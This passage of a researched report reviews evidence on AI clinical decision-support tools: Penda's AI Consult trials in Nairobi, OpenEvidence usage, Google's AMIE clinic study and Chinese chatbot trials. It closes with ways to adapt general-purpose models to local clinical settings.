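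Even the 98% may be too high. Clinicians rarely write down what everyone at a clinic knows, such as which tests its laboratory can run, and a reviewer from elsewhere may not know either. This could explain why the reviewers marked only 3 of the 115 harmful answers as unsuited to the culture or context, although Agweyu and colleagues write that inappropriate advice often involved unavailable tests or drugs. A test using pairs of cases that differ only in the list of drugs in stock would measure adaptation to local resources more directly.

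### The study of 39,849 visits

Korom and colleagues studied version 2 at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool, so the study compared clinicians working in the same places. For the others, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. After some staff left, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not.

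The headline number of visits is probably an error. The paper reports 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without, for a total of 39,579. OpenAI's summary gives the first figure as 20,859, with two digits swapped.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table covers the main period, from March onwards. Its last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's figures for the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

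| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits with an error, without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 49% |

OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physician raters, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked at OpenAI, which also advised Penda on developing the tool. Blinding the raters to the groups gave some protection against bias in their ratings, but not against bias in the choice of what to analyse or emphasise.

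A more basic limit is that when two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance. The raters also saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, with a median of about 600 characters by the end of the study compared with 490. Some of the reduction in errors may therefore reflect better records of much the same care.

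The results also depended on an active campaign by Penda. In February, when clinicians had the tool but little coaching, diagnostic errors fell by 6% and treatment errors by 4%, though both differences could have been due to chance. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached individual clinicians, and told them how their response to red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, but stayed at about 40% in the group without the tool. Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable. A clinic that installed the same software without this effort might see little benefit.

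The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

Patients' behaviour is also an unreliable guide to the quality of care. Those who received unsuitable medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only suitable ones (7.9% versus 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicines they wanted.

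### Two deaths

Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven about patients whose clinicians had the tool and five about patients whose clinicians did not. Each group included one death.

The patient who died in the group without the tool was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The silent software had produced several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. In the group with the tool, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen saturation died. The tool had recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw those alerts, because the death came early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear.

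Korom and colleagues consider both deaths potentially preventable if the clinicians had seen and followed the alerts. The alerts were relevant, but reviewers knew how each case ended. In the group without the tool, 45% to 50% of visits would also have started with a red alert, so a red alert before a death does not show that the software had detected an unusual danger.

The reports included no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but in three cases it failed to suggest a safer course. It did not flag a peptic ulcer misdiagnosis in a child, a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, or a positive stomach-infection test that the clinician had missed.

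### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a larger test of whether version 2 helps patients. Between April and July 2025, the researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics. They had randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial.

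The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. It included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew whether the clinician had used the tool.

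The analysis covered 9,347 patients after the researchers excluded those they could not reach and those who had seen more than one clinical officer. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

The adjusted odds ratio for failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This ratio compares the odds of failure in the two groups after allowing for which clinic and clinical officer the patient saw, and a value of 1 means no difference. The result is compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the researchers estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, ranging from 13 fewer to one more.

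The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Few tools that offer advice could halve a failure rate that is already this low. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimated that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a story by the US public broadcaster NPR.

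Six patients died and 27 went into hospital during the trial. Independent reviewers found no link between any of these events and the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

Failure was slightly more common with the tool in the raw counts (odds ratio about 1.08) but less common after adjustment. The result could reverse because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

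In a hypothetical example with two clinics, Clinic A has sicker patients, and most of them happen to see clinicians who have the tool.

| Clinic (invented counts) | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) |
| B | 20 of 2,500 (0.8%) | 9 of 1,500 (0.6%) |
| Both | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 89 of 4,000 (2.2%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because more of its patients come from the clinic where failure is common. This is Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis largely avoids the problem by comparing patients within the same clinic.

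The trial's analysis also adjusted for differences between individual clinicians, which could have a similar effect. The paper doesn't give the number of failures at each clinic, so the uneven spread is a likely but unproven explanation for the reversal.

Because the groups were so uneven, the adjusted result is the better estimate of the tool's effect. The "23% decrease in treatment failures" that NPR reports is the estimated reduction in the odds of failure after adjustment, not a reduction in the number of failures, which was higher in the group with the tool. Neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted difference is statistically significant.

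### Better notes, little change in prescribing

The six family physicians also rated the records of 2,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for an appropriate diagnosis, for a comprehensive note and for an appropriate treatment plan.

More concrete measures of care hardly changed. Among patients with a fever of at least 38 °C, clinicians made the correct decision about antibiotics for 42% with the tool and 46% without it. The trial also found no clear difference in the use of malaria drugs, new diagnoses of high blood pressure, or the detection of malnutrition in children. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a real improvement.

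The record system let clinicians copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so part of the improvement may be GPT-4o's wording rather than a change in what the patient received. A second explanation, which could also be true, is that better decisions made no difference that a two-week follow-up could detect. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the researcher Alastair Denniston points out that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up with little treatment.

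Unlike in the earlier study, the median visit took 11 minutes in both groups, and patients were equally satisfied. The model cost about 4 US cents per patient. Antibiotic costs were about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, which would cover the model but not necessarily the software, training and coaching that go with it.

### Were the red alerts right?

The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. It rated 494 as definitely safe and appropriate, 424 as mostly so, 40 as neutral, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

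Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's decision was unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 484 of those cases, the clinician must have followed the advice at least in part. Since the panel approved of 92% of the alerts, it probably thought most of these clinicians should have done more.

A review of red alerts can't show what the tool missed, but Korom and colleagues provide some evidence because their physicians rated visits regardless of colour. When the tool's last verdict on the treatment was green, physicians still found a treatment error in 34% of visits, compared with 68% when it was red. For diagnosis, the figures were 21% and 46%. The colours were therefore useful, but green did not rule out an error.

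The colours did not indicate whether physicians would find errors in test ordering. They found them in 31% of visits that ended in green and 29% of those that ended in red. Which tests to order depends heavily on what a clinic can do and normally does, so the model's ratings and the physicians' may have reflected different standards.

### What clinicians said about the tool

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and suggested checking his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. Njeri finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and says the rest are less useful but seldom wrong.

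In the survey by Korom and colleagues, all 36 respondents with the tool said it improved the quality of their care, and 75% said the improvement was substantial. But 21 of the 57 clinicians with the tool did not respond, and they may have liked it less. One respondent wrote, "It improves quality but also can mislead."

Several complaints were about context. One clinician asked for software that accounted for which drugs were available locally and what a clinic with few resources could do. Another described getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. In that case, the model apparently did not use information already in the notes, so adding more local information to the instructions would not necessarily help.

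Irrelevant advice can also make clinicians pay less attention to good advice. Agweyu and colleagues cite interviews and other research with Penda's staff, who reported losing confidence in version 1 when its answers did not fit their setting. This may be one reason they ignored so many of its useful warnings.

### Variation between Penda's clinics

Clinicians' use of the version 1 button varied widely between clinics. In July 2024, they used it in 29% of consultations at the Zimmerman clinic and 54% at Kawangware. By September, the figure was 81% at Kangemi and 41% at Umoja 2. These clinics had the same employer, software and model, so the difference must have come from the staff, the patients or how each clinic was run.

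Version 2 removed the need to press a button, but clinicians still differed in how they responded to the tool. During the 2025 study, the share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell from about 20% to almost zero among the tenth of clinicians who left the fewest unresolved. Those who left the most got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had stopped engaging with the tool.

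The quality of care also varied between clinics. After adjusting for access to the tool and for patients' age, sex and insurance, diagnostic errors were 39% less common than average at Kimathi Street and 33% more common at Sunton. A tool that catches errors could help more at clinics where errors are more common.

The trial nevertheless found little variation in the tool's effect. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured it, and the overall odds ratio was 0.76. The standard deviation of the effect across clinics was 0.22 on a logarithmic scale. If that is correct, about 95% of similar clinics would have true odds ratios between 0.5 and 1.2.

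However, the measure was imprecise and could plausibly have been as high as 0.67. At that value, the odds ratios would range from about 0.2 to 2.8, and the tool would greatly help patients at some clinics and harm them at others. The trial had only 196 treatment failures, or about 12 per clinic. At Kawangware, a 2% failure rate among the 24 patients without the tool would produce less than one failure. When a clinic has so little data, the statistical method also pulls its estimate towards the average, which makes the clinics look more alike. The trial did not detect much variation between clinics, but it had too little data to rule it out.

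### Rural and public clinics

The 16 clinics are too similar to show how the tool would perform elsewhere, even if it worked equally well at all of them. Every Penda clinic has the same electronic record, on-site laboratory and pharmacy, and programme of audits and training. An earlier system of fixed rules, along with other quality work, had also helped raise Penda's adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. The trial's patients were a narrow group as well. Only 136 of the 9,347 were over 55, and the researchers excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency treatment.

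The trial's researchers suggest that the tool might help more in clinics with lower standards of care, where there is more room to improve. That is plausible, but those clinics may also keep notes on paper, which the tool can't check, or have slow internet, which could delay an alert until the patient has left.

Some of the instructions could even be wrong elsewhere in Kenya. Penda's clinicians routinely note whether a feverish patient has travelled to an area with malaria, because they don't expect people to catch it in Nairobi. Telling the model not to give tropical diseases too much weight makes sense there, but in a rural clinic where malaria is common, it could lead the model to miss the most likely cause of a fever.

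## What other assistants in clinical use have shown

Few other assistants have been tested in a randomised trial like the one in Nairobi. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, of which only 19 were prospective randomised trials with real-world data. The published evidence on the tools that US doctors use most is mainly about how often doctors use them. Google has tested a chatbot on real patients while a physician watched, and a Chinese research group has run two large randomised trials.

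### OpenEvidence's users and their questions

OpenEvidence is a US platform that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, with references. In October 2026, *JAMA* published a study of its use by about 950,000 verified US clinicians, who had asked some 270 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Of the questions, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions.

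*OpenEvidence* (2026), a blog post for Swiss doctors, reports that 90% of users return from one month to the next, and that physicians asked about treatment (33.1% of questions) far more often than about diagnosis (13.9%). Most published tests of medical AI cover diagnosis or exam questions, so they are a poor guide to how well it gives the treatment advice that doctors most often ask for.

Clinicians often asked about fields other than their own. According to Nonalgorithmic, such questions made up at least 35% of the total in every specialty, and emergency medicine had the highest share, at 88%. The emergency medicine figure may be less alarming than it looks, because emergency doctors treat every kind of illness, and a question about a heart attack could count as cardiology even though it is part of their job.

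Even a tool for clinicians can't safely assume that its reader is an expert on the question. OpenEvidence can rely on its user being a clinician, which a public chatbot usually can't check, but the user might be a dermatologist asking how to treat an irregular heartbeat. If the answer recommends a blood thinner "unless contraindicated", a cardiologist would know the exceptions, but the dermatologist might not, and would also be less likely to notice if the answer was wrong for this patient. Physicians within ten years of graduation, who have had less time to learn such exceptions, use OpenEvidence most relative to their numbers.

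Usage data can therefore show where a missing fact is likely to do harm, but the researchers did not measure whether the answers were right, whether they changed care or what happened to patients. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and *JAMA*'s publisher licenses content to the platform. The journal's accompanying editorial warns that citing a source does not guarantee that the tool has interpreted it correctly or that it applies to the patient.

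### Google's supervised clinic study

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. Two missed the appointment, leaving 98 for analysis.

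AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model, without further medical training. Its developers adapted the model through prompts and a fixed sequence of stages. AMIE first asked about the main complaint, then chose further questions based on the possible diagnoses and the missing information. Before suggesting any diagnosis, it summarised what it had understood and invited the patient to correct it. The patient's doctor received the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

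A physician watched all 100 chats live through a shared screen. The physician had to stop a chat if the patient seemed at risk of harming themselves or others, became very distressed by the chat, or asked to end it, or if the conversation could lead to clinical harm. No chat met these criteria, but the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%, even among similar patients.

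In the preprint, the watching physicians made remarks to three patients. They checked for a possible emergency with one, explained to another when to seek urgent care, and in the third case corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. AMIE may have assumed the wrong date, since its model's training data ended in January 2025. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), written after *The Lancet* published the study in October, reports that the physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats.

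AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice matched that diagnosis in 56%. Reviewers who had not seen AMIE's output took the final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks later. However, many of the doctors who wrote those charts had read AMIE's list before seeing the patient, and in 52 of the 98 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect AMIE's influence on the doctors.

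AMIE wrote a treatment plan for each patient, which neither the patient nor the doctor saw. Physicians who did not know who had written each plan rated AMIE's and the doctors' plans about equally appropriate and safe, but rated the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. This is probably because the doctors had context that AMIE lacked. They could examine the patient and knew what the clinic could arrange, while AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records. The doctors also had AMIE's transcript, so the study did not compare AMIE with doctors working alone.

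Records would not always have helped. Two more patients had to leave the study during their chats because they wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related or mental health problem, which the study excluded. In both cases, the clinic's system listed a different reason for the visit, so a chatbot that relied on the record would have started with the wrong problem.

The study could not test the situations where a missing fact is most dangerous. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and participants had to have a single main complaint, speak English as their primary language and use a computer rather than a phone. They were younger than the clinic's usual patients. Sivanathan and colleagues call this design responsible for a first study but the opposite of a test of unsupervised triage.

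The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how the visits would have gone without AMIE. Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits, and in 25 they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The title of Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), goes further than this design allows. In the preprint, the evidence for better relationships comes from surveys and from interviews with 20 patients and ten doctors.

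### Emergency departments and telemedicine

Emergency doctors often work with incomplete information, but language software for them has rarely been studied during live care. *From Triage to Discharge* (2026) reviewed 46 papers on the subject, of which 24 relied on past records and 21 on simulated or synthetic data. Only Ip and colleagues (2024) collected data alongside live care. None of the papers reported a system in clinical use within an emergency department's workflow, and only 11 used both human evaluation and automatic scores.

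Sivanathan and colleagues discuss two newer studies that had strong results but left the same gap. In one, an OpenAI model diagnosed real emergency cases better than attending physicians at every stage tested, but it was not significantly more likely to include diagnoses too dangerous to miss. In the other, an AI agent outperformed physicians on some of more than 500 past emergency cases.

The agent's simulated patients gave histories taken from discharge summaries, and the researchers excluded cases with incomplete records. Clinicians write a discharge summary after they have learned which facts mattered, so a model that works from one does not need to find out that a patient takes insulin or recently had surgery. These studies therefore show how well a model reasons from context that someone else has collected, and this is much easier than collecting the context itself.

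In a study of 1,094 real telemedicine encounters, Saenz and colleagues (2026) compared an autonomous primary care system's leading diagnosis with that of clinicians who had not seen it. The two agreed in 96.3% of encounters in which the system's confidence passed a set threshold, and in 87.0% of the rest. The study excluded patients with several unrelated problems or a very uncertain diagnosis. Sivanathan and colleagues point out that the choice of questions matters most for these patients.

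The confidence threshold did help, removing 82.1% of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the true one. A clinic could defer the excluded cases to a clinician. But confidence depends on the information the model is given. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a separate test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the researchers cut the patient's history from complete to 20% complete, the share of cases that models identified as not yet decidable rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

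### A chatbot before the specialist appointment

In China, many patients go straight to a large hospital without a referral, so the specialist knows nothing about them in advance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of PreA, a chatbot that interviews the patient before the consultation and writes a referral report. The trial ran at two teaching hospitals in western China, one in Guilin and one in Gansu province. It included 2,069 patients and family members who came on a patient's behalf, and 111 specialists in 24 fields.

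PreA was a chatbot that used a small OpenAI model. To adapt it to its users, the researchers asked 120 patients and carers, 36 community health workers, 15 physicians and 38 nurses from 11 provinces to look for harmful, biased or unsuitable answers, and changed its instructions in response. They then refined it using 300 simulated patients, some of whom had trouble understanding health information. PreA accepted speech or text, simplified its language where necessary and aimed to finish in eight to ten exchanges, because patients and doctors had little time.

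The researchers randomly assigned participants to use PreA alone, use it with a member of staff, or see the specialist without it.

| Measure | PreA alone | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the specialist's consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Patient's rating of how easy it was to communicate (1 to 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Specialist's rating of the report's value for coordinating care (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |

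Specialists spent about 11 seconds longer reading PreA's reports, so the net saving was a little over a minute per patient. Patients saved no conversation time overall, because they first spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot. The large difference in the specialists' ratings is less impressive than it looks, because the control group's reports contained only the patient's age and sex, and almost any summary would have been more useful.

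Patients also knew whether they had used the chatbot, which could have affected their ratings. It is less likely to have affected the length of consultations, which fell at both hospitals and across income and education groups. Help from staff made no significant difference. One fixed version of PreA therefore worked in 24 fields and for patients with very different backgrounds, at least for taking a history. The trial did not test treatment recommendations, which depend more on the site.

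The trial also doesn't show that care improved. The researchers trained a program to distinguish the notes of specialists who had received a PreA report from those of specialists who had not, and it did little better than chance. They take this as evidence that the specialists did not simply copy the chatbot, but it also means there was no detectable change in the specialists' decisions. A shorter consultation is useful in a crowded hospital, but it could leave less time for the patient to mention something the chatbot had missed.

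### Should a chatbot learn from local consultations?

Before the trial, Tao and colleagues tried another way of fitting PreA to its setting. They recorded 515 consultations in rural clinics and urban health centres in the same 11 provinces and trained a second version of the chatbot on the transcripts. Both versions then interviewed 300 simulated patients, and experts rated the resulting reports from 1 to 5 without knowing which version had produced them.

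| Part of the report | PreA | PreA with training on local consultations |
|---|---|---|
| History | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Diagnosis | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Choice of tests | 4.23 | 2.21 |

The extra training made the chatbot worse because it learned the habits of rushed clinics, including their unfriendly tone. It gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases and suggested no test in 39%, although the patients needed them. Local data can show what clinicians do under pressure rather than what they should do, so a model can closely match local practice and still give bad advice. The researchers ask whether such a model should "reflect local practices or help reform them".

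They recommend that developers work with local people instead of passively collecting local data. The experiment supports only part of this. Both versions of the model had been through the same consultation with patients and staff, and the second version's extra training then overrode its instructions. This shows that training on unselected consultations can undo careful instructions, which is a concern for any hospital that plans to train a model on its own records. But there was no version without local input, so neither the experiment nor the trial can show how much the work with local people improved the model. The experts who rated the reports had also helped to develop PreA.

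### A community chatbot in 11 provinces

The same research group ran a second trial outside hospitals. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested P&P Care, a health chatbot built on GPT-4o mini, with 2,113 residents of 11 Chinese provinces. The provinces ranged from Beijing and Shandong in the east to Xinjiang in the far west, and 59% of the participants lived in rural areas.

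Residents, health workers and researchers designed the chatbot together. They swapped roles, with researchers playing patients with little education and patients criticising the prototypes as designers would. Some of the problems they found were unrelated to medicine. Many older users wanted to speak instead of type, so the team added speech recognition. In a pilot, poor connections meant that only four of ten people in mountainous parts of Sichuan and Chongqing could complete a consultation, so the team reduced the chatbot's data use and added offline functions. In the full trial, 1.7% of rural participants and 1.0% of urban ones dropped out because of network problems.

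Both groups in the trial used P&P Care, but one group first had access to short videos on how to start a conversation with it, manage the time, steer the conversation and end it. The trial therefore tested the videos, not the chatbot. The researchers could not include a group with ordinary care because doctors were scarce and reluctant to be recorded.

Raters who did not know which group participants were in used the conversations to score how well each participant understood their own health needs. The average was 2.95 with the videos and 2.34 without, apparently out of 5. Participants' own ratings of their understanding hardly differed (3.79 and 3.72), so both groups overrated themselves, but the video group did so less. Conversations in the video group were also longer, which gave raters more opportunity to find evidence of understanding.

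The benefit was larger for people aged 40 or over (0.76 points) than for younger people (0.38), and larger in cities (0.73) than in rural areas (0.53). Older people may have had more to learn about chatbots. The researchers suspect that rural participants engaged less with the videos, but they did not track who watched them. A hospital could not assume from the overall average that the same videos would help a remote village as much as a city.

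P&P Care also scored higher than recordings of ordinary consultations, for example 4.13 against 2.86 for diagnosis. This comparison was not randomised, and the recordings came from different patients. In 39% of the recordings, the clinician also examined the patient, and a transcript captures little of what an examination reveals. The paper reports that all the chatbot's answers were safe and free of invented information. Over 21,202 conversational turns, it is more likely that the checks missed a problem than that none occurred.

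In the Oxford trial, members of the public left out facts that the models needed. One response is to teach people to use a chatbot, and another is to have the chatbot lead the interview. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 13,917 people in which chatbots that went through symptoms systematically before suggesting a diagnosis did better than chatbots that let the user lead. The two approaches could work together, but the trial of P&P Care did not compare them.

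*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* measured whether patients in Kenya recovered. Neither Chinese trial measured recovery, so the two trials provide good evidence about consultation times and conversations but none about whether the advice suited patients well enough to improve their health.

### Incidents and monitoring

Most of what is known about harm in live use comes from projects that paid people to look for it, such as Penda's, which collected safety reports, and AMIE's, which had physicians watch the system. Brodeur and colleagues mention two other closely supervised chatbots, Mo and Therabot. A physician has to rate each reply from Mo, which the company Alan Health runs, within 15 minutes. Researchers monitored every reply from Therabot, a mental health chatbot, and contacted patients if a reply was inappropriate or raised a safety concern. Both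 projects reported that staff seldom had to intervene.

A low rate of interventions suggests that obvious dangers are rare, but it is weaker evidence that contextual errors are rare, because a physician who reads only the conversation can easily miss them. To find them, a monitor would need the patient's record and some knowledge of the site, and would have to check later what care the patient received.

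Much everyday use has no such supervision. Bagla (2026) surveyed hospitalists, the doctors who care for patients on hospital wards, and found that two-thirds had started using AI without oversight from their institution. Most used it in fewer than a quarter of their patient encounters. Stanford Medicine's *clinical ai has boomed* (2026) notes that doctors often bypass their hospital's IT gatekeepers to use AI.

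If a hospital doesn't know that a doctor consulted a chatbot, it can't connect the chatbot to a later mistake. Its incident system would record a wrong prescription under the doctor's name. A small number of reported AI incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially if the incident form has no field for AI use.

### Widely used products without outcome evidence

There is no independent evidence that patients' health improves when clinicians use OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI (the AI tool of a medical reference service), or general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini directly. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that studies have compared these products on benchmarks, with disputed results, but that data linking them to patients' outcomes is lacking. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that the evidence is insufficient to claim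 that any of them will improve outcomes. The Kenyan trial doesn't provide this evidence for ChatGPT, because it tested AI Consult, which added its own instructions, automatic checks and coaching to GPT-4o.

Adam Rodman, a physician who also worked on Google's clinic study, sees OpenEvidence and UpToDate as reference works, and thinks nobody expects a reference work to affect outcomes by itself. This view is reasonable for looking up a dose, which is how he uses OpenEvidence, but less convincing when a doctor describes a patient and asks what to do. Unlike a textbook, a chatbot can apply general advice to the patient for the doctor, and may do so when it lacks a decisive fact. Rodman takes difficult cases to a general-purpose model for a second opinion.

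Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, prefers OpenEvidence's answers to those of general-purpose models, but told Spichak that following every recommendation for every patient would be "a huge waste of resources". He can discard the unsuitable ones because he knows his patients and his field. A doctor who asks about another specialty has less knowledge with which to judge the recommendations, and according to the *JAMA* study, at least a third of questions are of this kind.

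## Adapting a general-purpose model to a clinical setting

A doctor who knows the patient and the field can discard advice that doesn't fit. A clinic can reduce the need for this by adapting the model before anyone uses it. The clinic can write standing instructions, connect the model to the patient's record, supply local guidelines, train the model further, or send different questions to different components.

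In a hypothetical case, a nurse at a rural clinic sees a two-year-old girl who has had a fever of 39 °C for two days. Malaria is common in the district. The clinic has no laboratory, but it stocks a few basic drugs and malaria rapid tests, which need only a drop of blood. The nearest hospital is three hours away. If the nurse gives a model only the girl's age and temperature, it might suggest a blood count, a urine culture and a chest X-ray. These tests would be reasonable in a city hospital, but this clinic can't do any of them.

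### System prompts

The cheapest method is to describe the clinic in the system prompt. Here the prompt would state that the users are nurses, malaria is common and there is no laboratory. It would also list the tests and drugs in stock and give the distance to the hospital. The advice should then begin with danger signs that a nurse can check without equipment, such as whether the girl can drink, is unusually drowsy or has had a convulsion, and then move on to the rapid test.

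The software sends this description with every question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, so a 1,000-token description adds one cent per question. The greater burden is keeping the description up to date, which takes the time of someone who knows the clinic. If the rapid tests run out and nobody edits the description, the model will probably keep recommending them.

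A system prompt also applies to every patient, so a line such as "Malaria is common here" helps with most feverish children but could draw attention away from meningitis in a child who has it. Longer prompts can contradict themselves, as AI Consult's did. The effects of a prompt can also vary by model, as they did with the minimum-facts prompt for smoking advice.

### Access to the patient's record

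If the model is connected to the girl's medical record, it can calculate a dose from her weight and take into account that she finished malaria treatment ten days ago. Some rapid tests stay positive for weeks after successful treatment, so a positive result now is weaker evidence of malaria than it would be in a child who hadn't recently been treated.

The clinic has to pay for the connection and protect the data. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians* tells users not to enter identifiable health information unless they have a privacy agreement. OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI for Healthcare* (2026) describes a product for institutions that adds audit logs and controls over who can see what. In November, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* announced plugins and agents that work across different healthcare programs. These could spare a hospital from building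 some of the connections itself, but they can't connect to notes that a clinic keeps on paper.

More data also gives the model more to misread. If the girl's recorded weight is eight months old, a dose based on it will be too low. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes BRIDGE, a test of 95 language models on 87 tasks based on real clinical data in nine languages. Even the strongest commercial models were unreliable on tasks that resembled everyday clinical documentation.

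### Retrieval of local guidelines

Retrieval gives the model the rules the clinic is supposed to follow. In a common version, software splits the clinic's documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the nurse's question the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and adds those passages to the model's input.

For the girl, the right passage is the national guideline on feverish children at clinics without a laboratory. The answer can then include the country's first-choice malaria drug, the danger signs that mean she should go to hospital, and what to give her before the journey. The nurse can check the answer against that passage.

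*Battle of the Bots* illustrates why the text of a guideline matters. It tested 15 AI tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections. One guideline lists smoking as a risk factor for infection after a fracture, but most of the tools chose better-known risks such as diabetes or kidney disease. The evidence for listing smoking was weak, so a model could hardly have worked out that answer from general knowledge.

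Someone has to collect the documents and remove old versions. ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI's product for institutions, can draw on policies and care pathways that a hospital keeps in systems such as Microsoft SharePoint, but a rural clinic may have only a printed booklet.

The search can also find the wrong passage. A hospital guideline on fever in young children matches the nurse's question just as well as the clinic version, because the question doesn't mention that the clinic has no laboratory. Retrieval therefore works best with a system prompt that describes the site. Li and colleagues suggest that a future system could combine indirectly related evidence when no document covers the situation.

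### Further training

Fine-tuning, or further training, changes a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Developers show the model many questions paired with good answers and adjust the weights until it produces similar answers without instructions. To adapt a model to this clinic, they would need many cases like the girl's, with answers from people who know how to treat children without a laboratory.

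Fine-tuning is usually the most expensive method because experts have to prepare the examples, and the work may need repeating when a better base model appears. Developers can start from a model that already has medical training. In December 2026 Google released MedGemma 2, an open model trained to interpret health records and medical literature, according to *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers* (Hughes, 2026).

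Training a model on one task can make it worse at others. It can also teach the model bad habits, as it did when Tao and colleagues trained PreA on rushed consultations. If a clinic's staff have given antibiotics to almost every feverish child, a model trained on their notes will probably recommend the same. Training also can't keep up with weekly changes in the clinic's supplies. Li and colleagues point out that clinics can't easily share the work of training, because a model trained on patients' data may reveal some of that data.

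The case for training models specifically for medicine has weakened as general-purpose models have improved. In *GastroGPT*, experts gave a model built for gastroenterology 8.1 out of 10 on ten simulated cases, compared with 7.0 for an early version of Claude and 5.2 for GPT-4. In the more recent *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models did no better than several general-purpose ones, although MedGemma-27B often came second. The researchers warn that the models also differed in age, size and overall ability, so the result doesn't show that medical training is ineffective.

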